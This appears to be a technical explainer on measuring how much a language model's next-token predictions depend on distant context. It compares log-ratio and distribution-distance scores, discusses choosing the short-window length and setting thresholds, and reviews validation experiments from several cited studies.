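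Software also differs in which quantity it returns and which logarithm it uses. SciPy's Python function *jensenshannon* returns the distance, with natural logarithms by default. Quantargo's *Jensen-Shannon Divergence* documents an R function named JSD that uses base 2 by default, and a user on GitHub pointed out that the package's Jensen-Shannon "distance" is really the divergence. For Mara's unfiltered distributions, *jensenshannon* gives 0.503 and JSD gives 0.365. These distributions are a convenient test of unfamiliar code because each of the four possible conventions gives a different answer. Two distributions with no tokens in common would be a worse test, because with base 2 the distance and the divergence are both 1.

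The scale can be hard to follow even within one paper. When Vakilian and colleagues use LSDS to adjust text during generation, they lower the cut-off to 0.1225, which they describe as deliberately more liberal. Since 0.1225 is the square of 0.35, it may have begun as a distance of 0.35 and been converted into a divergence. This is a guess, however, and the published algorithm compares 0.1225 with the distance.

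The LSD has the same problem with bases. "Barn" scores 1.95 with natural logarithms and 2.81 with base 2, so the base determines whether it passes a cut-off of 2. Fang and colleagues clearly intend natural logarithms, because they give an LSD of 2.08, the natural logarithm of 8, for a token whose probability rises from 0.1 to 0.8. A cut-off of 2 therefore requires a token to become about 7.4 times as probable. "Barn" narrowly misses this, although the prediction clearly depends on the opening of the story.

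Researchers who filter the distributions before computing an LSD should use some protection against zeros. Filtering leaves "barn" with zero probability in the short-window distribution, so its LSD is infinite, or 13.6 if the researcher replaces the zero with one in a million.

### Why tiny probabilities distort ratios

A log-ratio gives the same score, 9.2, to a rise in a token's probability from 0.000001 to 0.01 and to a rise from 0.00001 to 0.1, because both are increases by a factor of 10,000. After the first rise, however, the token still has only a one per cent chance of coming next. The probability differences, about 0.01 and 0.1, distinguish the two cases.

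Small probabilities are also less reliable. During training, the correction to a token that did not come next is proportional to the probability the model gave it, so there is almost no correction when the model gives such a token a probability of one in ten thousand instead of one in a million. Shortening the input can change a probability this small a hundredfold for reasons that have little to do with the meaning of the distant text.

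Vakilian and colleagues tested the consequences on 5,153 passages from LAMBADA. For each passage, they calculated the probability difference and the log-ratio for the tokens in the vocabulary, and picked every token whose score exceeded a cut-off. The aim was to find the passage's actual last word among the tokens that the distant text favours. They filtered both distributions at 0.9 and replaced zeros with one in a million. Each passage then had one of four outcomes:

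| Outcome (% of passages) | Difference, cut-off 0.04 | Difference, cut-off 0.12 | Difference, cut-off 0.22 | Log-ratio, cut-off 0.5 | Log-ratio, cut-off 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right token picked, and the most probable of those picked | 66.8 | 61.4 | 53.3 | 60.3 | 38.5 |
| Right token picked, but a wrong one more probable | 10.0 | 4.4 | 1.5 | 10.7 | 1.4 |
| Only wrong tokens picked | 14.2 | 8.6 | 5.1 | 20.2 | 34.2 |
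| Nothing picked | 9.1 | 25.7 | 40.1 | 8.8 | 26.0 |

With the probability difference, a stricter cut-off reduces the share of passages in which only wrong tokens were picked from 14.2 to 5.1 per cent. With the log-ratio, that share rises from 20.2 to 34.2 per cent, even though a stricter cut-off should reduce mistakes.

The cut-offs are on different scales, so the fairest comparison is between settings that pick nothing about equally often. A cut-off of 0.12 for the difference and 5 for the log-ratio both leave about 26 per cent of passages without a pick. At those settings, passages where every pick is wrong are four times as common with the log-ratio as with the difference. The most probable pick is the right token in 38.5 per cent of passages with the log-ratio and 61.4 per cent with the difference.

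Arithmetic explains the log-ratio's odd behaviour. A token with a short-window probability above 0.0067 can never reach a log-ratio of 5, because its full-context probability cannot exceed 1. The strictest cut-off, 5, therefore excludes every right answer that the nearby words had already made slightly plausible. A wrong token that filtering removed from the short-window distribution is assigned a probability of one in a million there, so it passes the same cut-off with a full-context probability of only 0.00015. Raising the cut-off therefore removes right answers but keeps many of these wrong tokens.

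The log-ratio did even worse without filtering, because the vocabulary then includes many very improbable tokens, and the probability of some of them nearly always rises by a large factor. At a cut-off of 5, the log-ratio picked only wrong tokens in 61.7 per cent of passages and picked nothing in fewer than 1 per cent. Removing the filter hardly changed the results for the probability difference.

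This experiment is weaker evidence against the LSD than it may appear. Vakilian and colleagues searched the whole vocabulary for candidates, so any of thousands of improbable tokens could cause a mistake. Fang and colleagues score only the token that actually occurs in the text, and they also require a high enough LCL. A token whose probability rises from 0.00001 to 0.001 has an LSD of 4.6 and passes the first condition, but its LCL is −6.9, so it fails the second. Vakilian and colleagues tested the log-ratio without this second condition, although they suggest that the instability of ratios may be the reason for it.

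There are other ways to tame the ratio. When Fang and colleagues turn it into a training weight, they cap the ratio at 5, so that "barn" counts as 5 instead of 7. *Which Long Documents Matter?* (2026), a study of how to choose training documents, gives the formula for a method called LongFilter, which multiplies each LSD by the token's full-context probability and averages the results over a document:

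$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} P(x_i)\,\log\frac{P(x_i)}{Q(x_i)}$$

"Barn" contributes 0.7 × 1.95 = 1.36 to the sum, and the token that rose from 0.00001 to 0.001 contributes less than 0.005. Each contribution is the actual token's term in the KL divergence of the full-context prediction from the short-context one, so LongFilter falls between the two families of score.

Probability differences, by contrast, overlook tokens that distant text makes much more probable but still unlikely. In the example from Helm and colleagues, the earlier mentions of "Melquíades" raised the probability of its first token by only 0.015, which is below every cut-off in the LAMBADA experiment, even though the probability almost tripled. The LSD of 1.08 shows the change more clearly but is also below the cut-off of 2. Names, numbers and rare words often start from such low probabilities, so studies of them may do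 better to report the LSD and the LCL separately than to rely on a single yes-or-no test.

### Which score suits which text

While a model is generating text, there is no known next token to score. One could wait for the model to pick a token and calculate its LSD, but the result would depend partly on chance. In Mara's story, a model that samples from the full-context distribution picks "barn" seven times in ten, for a score of 1.95, "house" twice, for a score of zero, and "car" once, for a score of −1.95. A whole-distribution score is the same whichever word the model picks, but it has no sign, so it shows that the prediction changed without showing which words became more likely. Vakilian and colleagues therefore use both kinds of score in turn, LSDS to decide whether a prediction depends on distant text and the probability difference to find the words that the distant text makes more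 likely.

For text that already exists, the LSD is more specific and measures whether the distant text made the author's actual word easier or harder to predict, with a negative score meaning harder. If the story continued with "car", the word would score −1.95 and fail Fang and colleagues' test, but the Jensen-Shannon distance would be the same as for "barn". Researchers assessing how well a model uses long documents will usually want that distinction. A whole-distribution score, or the absolute value of the LSD, is more suitable for testing whether distant text affects the model at all.

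The third case is a question with one candidate answer, such as whether the opening of the story made the model more likely to say that the key is in the barn. The score should then cover only that answer and ignore changes in the rest of the vocabulary. If the answer is a single token, the probability difference is stable and easy to read. The sum of the LSDs is more practical for a longer answer, because the probability of a whole sentence is usually so close to zero that differences are too small to compare. Translation researchers use the same kind of log-ratio, called pointwise conditional cross-mutual information (P-CXMI), to measure how much the surrounding sentences help a model predict a given translation.

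If an answer has several acceptable wordings, the researcher should add up their probabilities in each run before comparing the runs. Suppose the full story gives "barn" a probability of 0.4 and "outbuilding" 0.3, while the short window gives them 0.1 and 0. Scoring only "barn" gives a difference of 0.3 and an LSD of 1.39. Adding the two words' probabilities gives 0.7 for the full story and 0.1 for the short window, so the difference and LSD return to the original 0.6 and 1.95.

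## Choosing the length of the short window

The comparison measures how much predictions depend on text outside the short window, so the researcher's choice of window length, *K*, determines what counts as "distant". Suppose the next word is a character's name that last appeared 200 tokens ago. With the same model and text, the name may get a high score if *K* = 32, because the window leaves out the earlier mention, but the score will probably be close to zero if *K* = 4,096, because the window includes it.

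### The lengths in use

| Short window | Used by | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 32 tokens | Vakilian and colleagues | Find predictions that need more than the last sentence or two |
| 64 tokens | Vakilian and colleagues, in one test | Fit a complete line of a record into the window |
| A tenth of the text | Vakilian and colleagues, as a variation | Adapt the window to texts of different lengths |
| 4,096 tokens | Fang and colleagues | Evaluate models on documents of up to 32,000 tokens |
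| 8,000 tokens | Helm and colleagues | Find tokens that training on long texts should emphasize |

The choice of 32 tokens comes partly from work on n-gram models, which predict the next word from counts of short word sequences. Vakilian and colleagues report that Infini-gram, an n-gram model with no fixed limit on sequence length, typically captures dependencies of at most 32 tokens. Predicting a token flagged at this length therefore probably requires more than the local patterns these counts capture.

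The short window was doubled from 32 to 64 tokens for a test based on LongEval, in which the model had to repeat a value from a recent line of a record. A 32-token window could have cut that line in half, making a value that was meant to be local look distant.

Fang and colleagues give *K* = 64 as an example when they define the LSD, but their experiments use 4,096 (and, in one training run, about 1,000). Setting *K* to 64 would therefore measure something quite different from what they measured. Llama-2, which they train to handle 32,000 tokens, originally had a context limit of 4,096, so a token flagged with *K* = 4,096 depends on text that the original model could not have had in its input.

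### A test of four lengths

Vakilian and colleagues compared windows of 8, 16, 32 and 64 tokens, using Mistral-7B-Instruct and 5,000 samples from GovReport, a collection of US government reports. The full contexts had 100 to 1,000 tokens. At each length, they sorted the tokens into two groups with their reference test (an LSD above 2 and an LCL of at least −1), then checked how well LSDS separated the groups.

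LSDS was generally higher for the long-context tokens at all four lengths, but the groups overlapped more at 8 and 16 tokens than at 32 and 64. With 8 tokens, nearly 20 per cent of the short-context tokens exceeded the detection threshold. With 32 and 64 tokens, LSDS missed fewer than 5 per cent of the long-context tokens. The first figure is a false-alarm rate and the second is a miss rate, so they don't show how much either rate changed with the length.

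Some of the false alarms may be real changes in the prediction that the reference test misses. An eight-token window holds only about as much text as "She went back to fetch it from the", and in a longer sentence it may cut off the subject or the verb. Suppose the actual next word is "the". With eight tokens, the model gives "a" a probability of 0.7 and "the" 0.3. With the full text, it gives "the" 0.6 and "his" 0.4. The probability of "the" has only doubled, so its LSD is 0.69 and the reference test classifies it as a short-context token. But the LSDS is 0.64 with natural logarithms, above the usual cut-off of 0.6. The experiment would count this as a false alarm, although the missing text clearly changed the prediction.

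### Whether different lengths flag the same tokens

These results favour 32 or 64 over 8 for matching LSDS to the reference test. They don't show that the two longer windows flag the same tokens, because Vakilian and colleagues recomputed the reference labels for each length. If the model can predict a word only from another word 20 tokens back, both scores are high at *K* = 8, which makes the token long-context. At *K* = 32 both are low, which makes it short-context. LSDS and the reference test agree at both lengths, even though the label has reversed.

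A different experiment would test whether the labels depend on *K*:

1. Choose one sample of tokens, each with much more text before it than the longest window to be tested.
2. Run the model once on the full context and once on each short window.
3. Apply the same score and threshold at every length. Adjusting the threshold for each *K* would give the flags a second reason to change.
4. For each pair of lengths, calculate the overlap between the sets of flagged tokens, *F*:

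$$\text{overlap}(K_1, K_2) = \frac{|F_{K_1} \cap F_{K_2}|}{|F_{K_1} \cup F_{K_2}|}$$

Suppose that, out of 1,000 tokens, 120 are flagged at *K* = 32, 80 at *K* = 64, and 70 at both. The overlap is 70 of the 130 tokens flagged at either length, or 0.54. The 50 tokens flagged only at 32 probably depend on something 33 to 64 tokens back. The 10 flagged only at 64 are more surprising, because the longer window moved their predictions further from the full-context ones. A reader given only the totals of 120 and 80 could not tell that these 10 tokens exist.

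A researcher can also collect predictions for every context length at once. *Black-box language model explanation by context length probing* (2022) describes a table with a row for each position in the text and a column for each context length. When the model processes a segment, its first prediction has one token of context, its second has two, and so on, which fills a diagonal of the table. Starting a new segment at every token fills the rest. Running the model once per token to get predictions with 1,024 tokens of context therefore also gives the predictions for every shorter length.

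The complete table is difficult to store because, for a 10,000-token document and a vocabulary of 100,000, it would hold about a trillion probabilities. Computing each score immediately and saving only the score reduces the total to about ten million numbers.

### Windows that grow with the text

Vakilian and colleagues also tried setting the window to a tenth of the text's length, which gave windows of 10 to 100 tokens on the GovReport samples. LSDS still separated the two groups, and Vakilian and colleagues suggest that a proportional window may transfer better between datasets. For the shortest samples, though, the window is barely longer than the eight-token window that produced many false alarms.

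The extra run now takes more compute as the text gets longer. A 6,000-token text needs a 600-token window, about 19 times as long as the fixed one, and a 100,000-token text needs a 10,000-token window.

A proportional window also changes what counts as distant from one text to another. A name 200 tokens back is distant in a 1,000-token text, where the window is 100 tokens, but local in a 6,000-token text, where the window is 600. If *K* is a tenth of the text so far, what counts as distant changes even within one document.

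Setting the short window as a proportion of the text can make results hard to interpret. When Vakilian and colleagues searched for the shortest sufficient window in steps of ten per cent, their stricter similarity criterion produced a cluster of predictions that seemed to need nearly the whole text. They repeated the search in steps of 50 tokens and traced the cluster mainly to short texts, especially those of up to 200 tokens. A prediction that needs all of a 200-token text uses less context than one that needs a tenth of a 6,000-token text. A proportional window suits questions about shares of a document, such as whether a summary depends on the document's first nine tenths, but a fixed window is easier to interpret for questions about distance.

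### Why scores do not fall steadily as the window grows

One might expect each extra token in the window to bring the prediction closer to the full-context one, but it can also move the prediction away. Suppose that in Mara's story a 500-token window takes in a scene set inside the house, while the hiding of the key is much further back:

| Input | barn | house | car | Jensen-Shannon distance from the full-context prediction |
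|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last 32 tokens | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.50 |
| Last 500 tokens, with the scene in the house | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| Window that reaches the hiding of the key | 0.65 | 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Full story | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 |

The distances use natural logarithms and no filtering. The scene in the house makes the model's prediction worse, so the score rises and then falls as the short window gets longer. With a cut-off of 0.52, this token would count as long-context with a short window of 500 tokens but not with one of 32.

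Fang and colleagues found tokens in GovReport that were less probable with the longer context. In *Effective Context in Transformers* (2026), Fesharaki, Rami and Tchamkerten note that the lowest achievable average loss never rises as the context gets longer, because an ideal predictor can always ignore the extra text. This result doesn't rule out such tokens, because it applies to averages, and extra text that helps in most cases can still mislead in a few. Real models also can't always ignore irrelevant text.

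The score can fall suddenly as the short window gets longer. If the sentence "Mara hid the key in the barn" begins 20,000 tokens before the prediction, a window of 19,990 tokens leaves it out and one of 20,000 includes it. Adding those ten tokens could cause almost all of the drop from 0.54 to 0.05. A window that starts just after a needed word can therefore give a much higher score than a slightly longer window would.

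*The Role of Sparsity for Length Generalization in Transformers* (2025) gives some evidence that a few earlier tokens often account for most of the difference in loss between full and truncated inputs. It compares the loss on a token when the model has the full context, only the most recent tokens, or the most recent tokens plus a few selected earlier ones. Adding the selected tokens brought the loss nearly back to its full-context level. The full context was only 128 tokens long, so the experiment provides little evidence about dependencies across thousands of tokens.

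Scores for single tokens can drop suddenly even though Munsik Kim found that the average difference between full and truncated predictions declines smoothly. If one token's score drops at 100 tokens, another's at 700 and another's at 3,000, the average over many such tokens falls gradually. A reader who saw only a plot of the average might mistakenly conclude that every prediction depends a little on text at every distance.

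### The same number of tokens can cover different amounts of text

In ordinary English, 32 tokens cover about two dozen words, but fewer in a passage full of rare names or long numbers. For a model that processes single characters, 32 tokens cover only five or six words.

The average number of characters per token does not show how often a window falls short. Fesharaki and colleagues instead propose measuring the number of characters, *S*, in many windows of *K* tokens and finding a length *s* that nearly all of them reach:

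$$\Pr[S < s] \le \varepsilon$$

In tests with several tokenizers on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, windows of 128 tokens reliably covered about 384 to 640 characters, or three to five characters per token. Long and short tokens balance out less in shorter windows, so a researcher using *K* = 32 should measure the number of characters directly.

They also prove a bound on how much the occasional short window can matter. For text in which each character depends on a fixed number of earlier ones, the lowest achievable losses in bits per character satisfy

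$$\text{loss}_{\text{tokens}}(K) \le \text{loss}_{\text{characters}}(s) + \varepsilon\,\frac{\log_2 |V|}{\alpha}$$

where |*V*| is the size of the vocabulary and *α* is the average number of characters per token. With a vocabulary of 32,000, four characters per token and one window in a hundred falling short, the last term is 0.037 bits. Natural language meets the assumption only approximately, and the bound applies to the best possible predictor, which a trained model may not match.

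Differences between languages raise the same problem. Vakilian and colleagues searched for the shortest sufficient window, starting at 32 tokens, in English Wikipedia articles and in translations into seven other languages, including Thai and Arabic. If the tokenizer splits Thai into more pieces than English, 32 tokens contain less Thai text, and some of the differences between languages may come from the tokenizer. The researchers also tested Python code, where a line such as "for i in range(len(items)):" takes roughly ten tokens. Three such lines fill the window, and the definition of "items" is often further back.

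To compare two models with different tokenizers, one can cut the text at the same word for both and let the number of tokens differ. When the evaluator and the tested model use different tokenizers, Fang and colleagues convert the evaluator's flagged tokens back into text and score only the tested model's tokens that match that text. They measure the window length in the evaluator's tokens.

Windows that cover the same amount of text can still contain different amounts of information. Fesharaki and colleagues show this with four symbols written as the bit pairs 00, 01, 10 and 11. If a window contains the bits 101, the next bit may start a new symbol (1|01) or complete one that began with 1 (10|1). Both are consistent with the window, so a model that processes single bits may make worse predictions than one that processes whole symbols. Models that process characters or bytes may have a similar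 disadvantage when the window is short.

### A setting that did not suit the data

Prasad, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality*, used the long-short comparison on much shorter texts. They trained Gemma-3 4B on school mathematics problems with solutions written in 14 styles, from bare answers to long explanations with checks. They compared how well different measurements of the training solutions predicted the accuracy each style produced. One of these measurements was LongPPL, Fang and colleagues' name for perplexity calculated only on flagged tokens.

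| Measurement | Rank correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| LongPPL, *K* = 64 | 0.60 |
| LongPPL, *K* = 256 | 0.62 |
| Ordinary perplexity | 0.82 |

A higher correlation means that lower perplexity better predicted which styles gave higher accuracy. Selecting long-context tokens made the prediction worse, and quadrupling the window hardly changed the result. With only 14 styles, the size of the gap is uncertain.

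Prasad and colleagues suggest that the solutions fit well within both windows, which would leave LongPPL little to measure. When a solution and its question fit inside the window, the full and short inputs are identical, so every LSD is zero and there are no flagged tokens to average. This can explain only part of the result, because the average solution length ranged from 9 to 879 tokens across the 14 styles, and it exceeded 64 tokens in 11 of them and 256 tokens in 8.

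A more general explanation is that LongPPL was the wrong measure for this question. How easily a model learns from a solution may depend on all of its steps, including those that follow directly from the previous line, and LongPPL discards such tokens by design, so changing *K* would not help. The result is weak evidence against LongPPL as a test of long-document ability, its original purpose, but it shows that values of *K* and thresholds from one kind of text may not suit another.

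### A procedure for choosing *K*

1. **Start from the question.** To test whether a model uses anything beyond the current sentence, *K* should cover a sentence, and 32 or 64 tokens is reasonable for English prose. To test whether it uses earlier chapters, *K* should be about the length of a chapter. For a model whose context limit has been extended, the old limit is a natural choice. If the location of the relevant passage is known, the window should stop short of it and contain no repetition of it.

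2. **Check what the window contains.** Print a few dozen windows and measure how many words or lines they cover, especially the shortest ones. Exclude tokens with little text before the window, because their two inputs are nearly the same.

3. **Use at least two lengths, and the same tokens for all of them.** *A scaling law of contextual persistence in human language* (2026) includes only documents long enough to provide a complete context at every length it tests. Otherwise, the longer windows would be measured on a different set of documents. Doubling is an economical way to space the lengths. The eight windows from 32 to 4,096 contain 8,160 tokens in total, less than twice as many as the longest one alone.

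4. **Plot the score against *K*.** Show some individual tokens as well as the average, and add more lengths wherever a score drops sharply. If a token's label changes between two neighbouring lengths, report the change and not just one of the labels.

5. **Where word order matters, add a shuffled control.** *A scaling law of contextual persistence in human language* measures perplexity at each length with the preceding tokens in their original order and again in random order. The difference separates the benefit of the order from that of the words alone. In Mara's case, one could shuffle only the text outside the short window. If "barn" became just as probable as with the intact story, the presence of words such as "key" and "barn" would be enough to explain the high score, and the model might not be using the sentence about where she hid the key.

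## Setting a threshold and testing the flags

A researcher picks a cut-off and flags every token that scores above it. For LSDS, the Jensen-Shannon distance between the two filtered predictions, Vakilian and colleagues use a fixed cut-off of 0.6 on ordinary text and a much lower one for generating text. Fang and colleagues flag a token when it has both an LSD above 2 and an LCL above −2.

A cut-off can also be relative to the other scores in the same example. Sarti, Chrupała and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the Plausibility of Context Reliance in Neural Machine Translation*, flag tokens that score more than one standard deviation above the example's average. This rule adapts to the scale of the scores, but it flags a token or two in almost any text, even if no prediction there depends on distant words.

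To test a threshold, researchers need tokens whose dependence on distant text they already know. The true-positive rate is the share of long-context tokens that the test flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of short-context tokens that it flags. Precision is the share of flags that are correct.

### Planting facts at a known distance

Vakilian and colleagues tested LSDS on prompts in which they controlled where the answer appeared. They used the long records of LongEval, in which every line has a name and a number. In some prompts the model had to produce a line's name that appeared in the last 32 tokens, and in others a number that appeared only much earlier. With Mistral-7B-Instruct, the near answers mostly had an LSDS of 0.4 or less, and the distant ones mostly had 0.7 or more. LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2-7B gave similar results.

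In this version, however, the near answers are names and the distant ones are numbers, so LSDS might be higher for numbers regardless of distance. A stricter version asks for a number in both cases and takes the near one from a recent line. This is the test that needed a 64-token window, to fit a whole line. LSDS still separated the two groups, so the kind of answer does not explain the gap.

In another version, the researchers inserted a sentence giving a random six-digit "magic number" into government reports and Reddit stories, then ended the text with a prompt for that number. A case counted as short-context if the sentence was within the last 32 tokens and as long-context if it was further back. Scores were again consistently higher for the long-context cases. But the researchers kept only the cases in which the model gave the right number, so the experiment doesn't cover distant facts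 that the model overlooked or confused with something else.

Random numbers are also unusually easy to detect, because few predictions in ordinary prose change as completely when the context is removed. Suppose the model predicts one digit at a time. Each of the ten digits has a probability of about 0.1 without the inserted sentence, and the right digit has a probability near 1 with it. The unfiltered distance is then 0.72 with natural logarithms, compared with 0.50 for Mara's story.

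Planted evidence can be closer to normal language. *MWE-ECL* (2026) describes prompts that end with an ambiguous phrase such as "spill the beans". A sentence at the start settles whether the phrase is literal or figurative, and up to 128,000 tokens of neutral filler separate that sentence from the phrase. The ending and the answer options stay the same whichever meaning is correct, and a control version leaves out the opening clue. *MWE-ECL* acknowledges that this design still sacrifices some naturalness, and the study does not test LSDS. But its prompts would suit such a test, because any difference in predictions between a prompt and its control must come from the distant clue.

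### Labels for ordinary text

Ordinary documents don't come with marks showing which tokens need distant text. Vakilian and colleagues therefore create reference labels using the actual next token, which LSDS does not need. They use two kinds of label:

- **The minimal-length label** depends on the minimal context length (MCL), the shortest window from which the model predicts the actual next token correctly and confidently. Confidence here means a lead of at least 0.2 over the second most probable token. A token is long-context if its MCL is more than 32 tokens. The label exists only for tokens that the model predicts well. (The main text of the paper says "at least 32", but the search starts at 32, so that rule would make every token long-context. The appendix gives the workable version.)
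- **The likelihood label** is the reference test from the comparison of window lengths, here with a 32-token window. A token is long-context if its LSD is above 2 and its LCL is at least −1.

The researchers tested LSDS against these labels on government reports and Reddit stories, using the same three models. At a threshold of 0.6, LSDS flagged 80 to 90 per cent of the tokens labelled long-context and fewer than 5 to 10 per cent of those labelled short-context. They report the same pattern for both labels.

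A separate experiment looked for the best threshold under different nucleus filters. It used the likelihood label and the same set-up as the comparison of window lengths, with 5,000 samples from GovReport. To choose each threshold, the researchers maximized Youden's *J*, a statistic from medical testing:

$$J = \text{true-positive rate} - \text{false-positive rate}$$

A perfect test has a *J* of 1. A test that flags everything, nothing or a random selection has a *J* of about 0.

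| Nucleus filter | Best threshold | *J* | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.49 | 0.834 | 0.967 | 0.133 | 0.268 | 87.2% |
| 0.95 | 0.53 | 0.831 | 0.950 | 0.119 | 0.286 | 88.4% |
| 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.840 | 0.954 | 0.114 | 0.296 | 88.9% |
| 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.816 | 0.895 | 0.079 | 0.361 | 91.9% |

The best threshold rises from 0.49 to 0.62 as the filter removes more tokens, so a published threshold is only meaningful together with its filter. For a filter of 0.9, the best threshold is 0.55, which is a little less strict than the usual cut-off of 0.6.

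Vakilian and colleagues choose the 0.9 filter because it has the highest *J*, but that is only 0.006 higher than with no filter. The sample contains about 240 long-context tokens, so missing one or two more of them would erase the difference. The table gives much stronger evidence for matching the threshold to the filter than for choosing any particular filter.

### Why most of the flags are wrong

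With the 0.9 filter, LSDS catches 95 per cent of the labelled long-context tokens, yet fewer than a third of its flags are correct. The reason is that long-context tokens are rare. If *π* is their share of all tokens, known as the base rate, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi \times \text{TPR}}{\pi \times \text{TPR} + (1-\pi) \times \text{FPR}}$$

where TPR and FPR are the true-positive and false-positive rates. Putting in 0.296, 0.954 and 0.114 and solving for *π* gives 0.048, or about 5 per cent. For 1,000 predictions, the results would be:

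| | Labelled long-context | Labelled short-context | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 46 | 109 | 155 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 843 | 845 |
| Total | 48 | 952 | 1,000 |

The test wrongly flags only about one in nine short-context tokens, but these tokens are 20 times as common as long-context ones, so wrong flags outnumber correct ones by more than two to one.

Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is misleading here. The test is right in 889 of the 1,000 cases, or 88.9 per cent. A test that never flagged anything would be more accurate, with 952 correct decisions, but it would find no long-context tokens. Youden's *J* is zero for such a test.

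However, *J* also weights the two kinds of error implicitly. With 20 short-context tokens for each long-context one, missing one long-context token lowers *J* as much as 20 false flags. That may be reasonable if a program only makes a small adjustment at each flag, but not if a person has to check every one. Using the 0.8 filter with its threshold of 0.62 would miss about three more long-context tokens per 1,000 predictions and avoid 33 false flags. Someone checking by hand might well prefer it, even though its *J* is lower.

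Precision also depends on the proportion of long-context tokens, so it can differ between collections of texts. With the same true-positive and false-positive rates, it would be 89 per cent in a test where half the tokens were long-context, but only 8 per cent if one in a hundred were.

The base rate, or share of tokens selected, varies widely between documents. Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early*, applied Fang and colleagues' rule, with its window of about 4,096 tokens, to 10,000 long documents from GovReport. It selected 1.42 per cent of the tokens overall, and between 6 and 7,127 tokens per document. When Shen and colleagues applied the rule to 50 GovReport documents with a different evaluator, it selected a total of 3,920 tokens in 49 of them and none in the other. *Which Long Documents Matter?* reports that the base rate also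 rises steadily within documents of up to 128,000 tokens, where later tokens have more text outside the short window.

Some of the 109 false flags may reflect real dependence on distant context. In Mara's story, for example, "barn" has an LSDS of 0.73 but narrowly misses the label's LSD cut-off, so the evaluation would count it as a false flag. The precision of 0.296 measures agreement with the label, so the share of flags that reflect real dependence could be higher.

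### What the likelihood condition removes

Fang and colleagues tested their own rule on LongEval, where only the number in the expected response needs the record. In "The register content in line tender-clause is 45129", the digits are answer tokens and the rest are not. Using Mixtral-8x7B, the researchers measured how accurately different rules separated the two groups:

| Rule | Accuracy |
|---|---|
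| LSD alone | 85.6% |
| LSD and LCL together | 98.2% |

Most answer tokens had an LSD above 2, and most non-answer tokens had an LSD below 0.5. A small proportion of non-answer tokens had higher values, and using LSD alone misclassified them as answers. The second condition removes these tokens because their LCLs were lower than those of the answer tokens, which means the model still predicted them badly with the whole record available.

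Accuracy again needs to be read with caution, because most tokens are not part of the answer. In the example, five of the response's perhaps two dozen tokens are digits, so labelling every token a non-answer would be right almost 80 per cent of the time. Compared with that baseline, 85.6 per cent is a modest result, while 98.2 per cent is still a strong one.

The second condition matters in ordinary documents too. The researchers calculated the perplexity of nine models on the flagged tokens in GovReport and compared it with the models' scores on three long-context benchmarks. If the flags pick out tokens that really test the use of distant text, lower perplexity should go with higher scores, giving a correlation near −1. They tried four pairs of cut-offs:

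| LSD above | LCL above | LongBench | LongEval | RULER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −2 | −0.96 | −0.86 | −0.84 |
| 2 | −1 | −0.96 | −0.92 | −0.92 |
| 1 | −2 | −0.91 | −0.73 | −0.69 |
| 1 | −1 | −0.97 | −0.88 | −0.87 |

Without the LCL condition, the correlations ranged from −0.34 to 0.11. Having both conditions matters much more than the exact cut-offs, although nine models are too few to rank the four pairs of cut-offs with confidence. The researchers also checked whether the flags merely mark repeated phrases. Perplexity on word sequences that had already appeared in the text had correlations of only −0.41 to −0.05, so repetition alone does not explain the result.

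Benchmark scores are a useful check on the flags because they do not come from comparing full and shortened inputs. But they test the flagged tokens only as a group, so the correlation could be strong even if many individual flags are wrong.

### How much of the agreement is built in

In the tests of LSDS on ordinary text, the likelihood label is computed from the same model and the same two inputs as the score, so some of their agreement comes from how they are calculated. The tests with planted facts don't have this weakness.

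A token that only just qualifies as long-context has a full-context probability of 0.37 and a short-window probability of at most 0.05. Treating all the other tokens as a single outcome cannot increase the Jensen-Shannon distance, so the unfiltered distance is at least the distance between (0.37, 0.63) and (0.05, 0.95), which is 0.29 with natural logarithms. If the full-context probability is 0.9, this minimum rises to 0.59, almost the usual cut-off. Confident predictions labelled long-context therefore have a high LSDS almost automatically.

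This weakens the true-positive rate as evidence more than it weakens the false-positive rate. The label's definition does not require short-context tokens to have a low LSDS, because the rest of the distribution can change a lot while the actual next token stays about as probable as before.

The minimal-length label is less closely tied to the score than the likelihood label is. Suppose the right token leads the next most probable one by 0.60 to 0.40 with the full context and by 0.59 to 0.41 with 32 tokens. The lead falls from 0.20 to 0.18, so the model no longer counts as confident and the token is labeled long-context, even though the unfiltered distance is below 0.01. Because the minimal-length label and the score can disagree like this, their agreement on real documents is better evidence than the score's agreement with the likelihood label.

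Neither label can detect a dependence on distant context that the model fails to use. If a weak model failed to use the opening of Mara's story, the LSDS would be zero and the likelihood label would be short-context, so the evaluation would count the decision as correct. The token would get no minimal-length label, because the model never predicts it correctly.

Fang and colleagues had a related problem when they used each of their nine models to select the tokens for its own evaluation. Perplexity on those tokens ranged only from 1.64 to 1.92, compared with 2.08 to 3.70 when Qwen2-72B-Instruct selected them. The LCL condition selects tokens that the model already predicts fairly well, so every model did well on its own selection. Taking the labels from a stronger model would similarly make a test of LSDS more independent, because the two models would be less likely to miss the same passages.

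### Checks against human readers

Human judgements offer a more independent test. Sarti and colleagues compared several scores with human annotations in English–French translation, where the right word can depend on an earlier sentence. For example, "bow" in "Hand me that bow" becomes *arc* if the speakers have been discussing shooting and *ruban* if they have been wrapping a present. The researchers used 650 examples with annotated pronouns or ambiguous words, and measured how removing the earlier sentences from each one changed the model's predictions for the same French translation.

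KL divergence matched the annotations at least as well as the scores that follow a single token did. The single-token scores did well when the model needed the earlier sentences to choose the right word, but less well on the full test set. These results give some support to scores that compare whole distributions, such as LSDS, although the study didn't include the Jensen-Shannon distance and its contexts were only a few sentences long.

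The researchers also found that several flags were right even though they disagreed with the annotations. In one group, the flagged words were *vous* and *toi*, the formal and informal words for "you". The choice between them depended on how the characters had addressed each other earlier, but the annotations covered only the gender of pronouns. The measured agreement is therefore a lower bound, and the same may be true of LSDS's precision.

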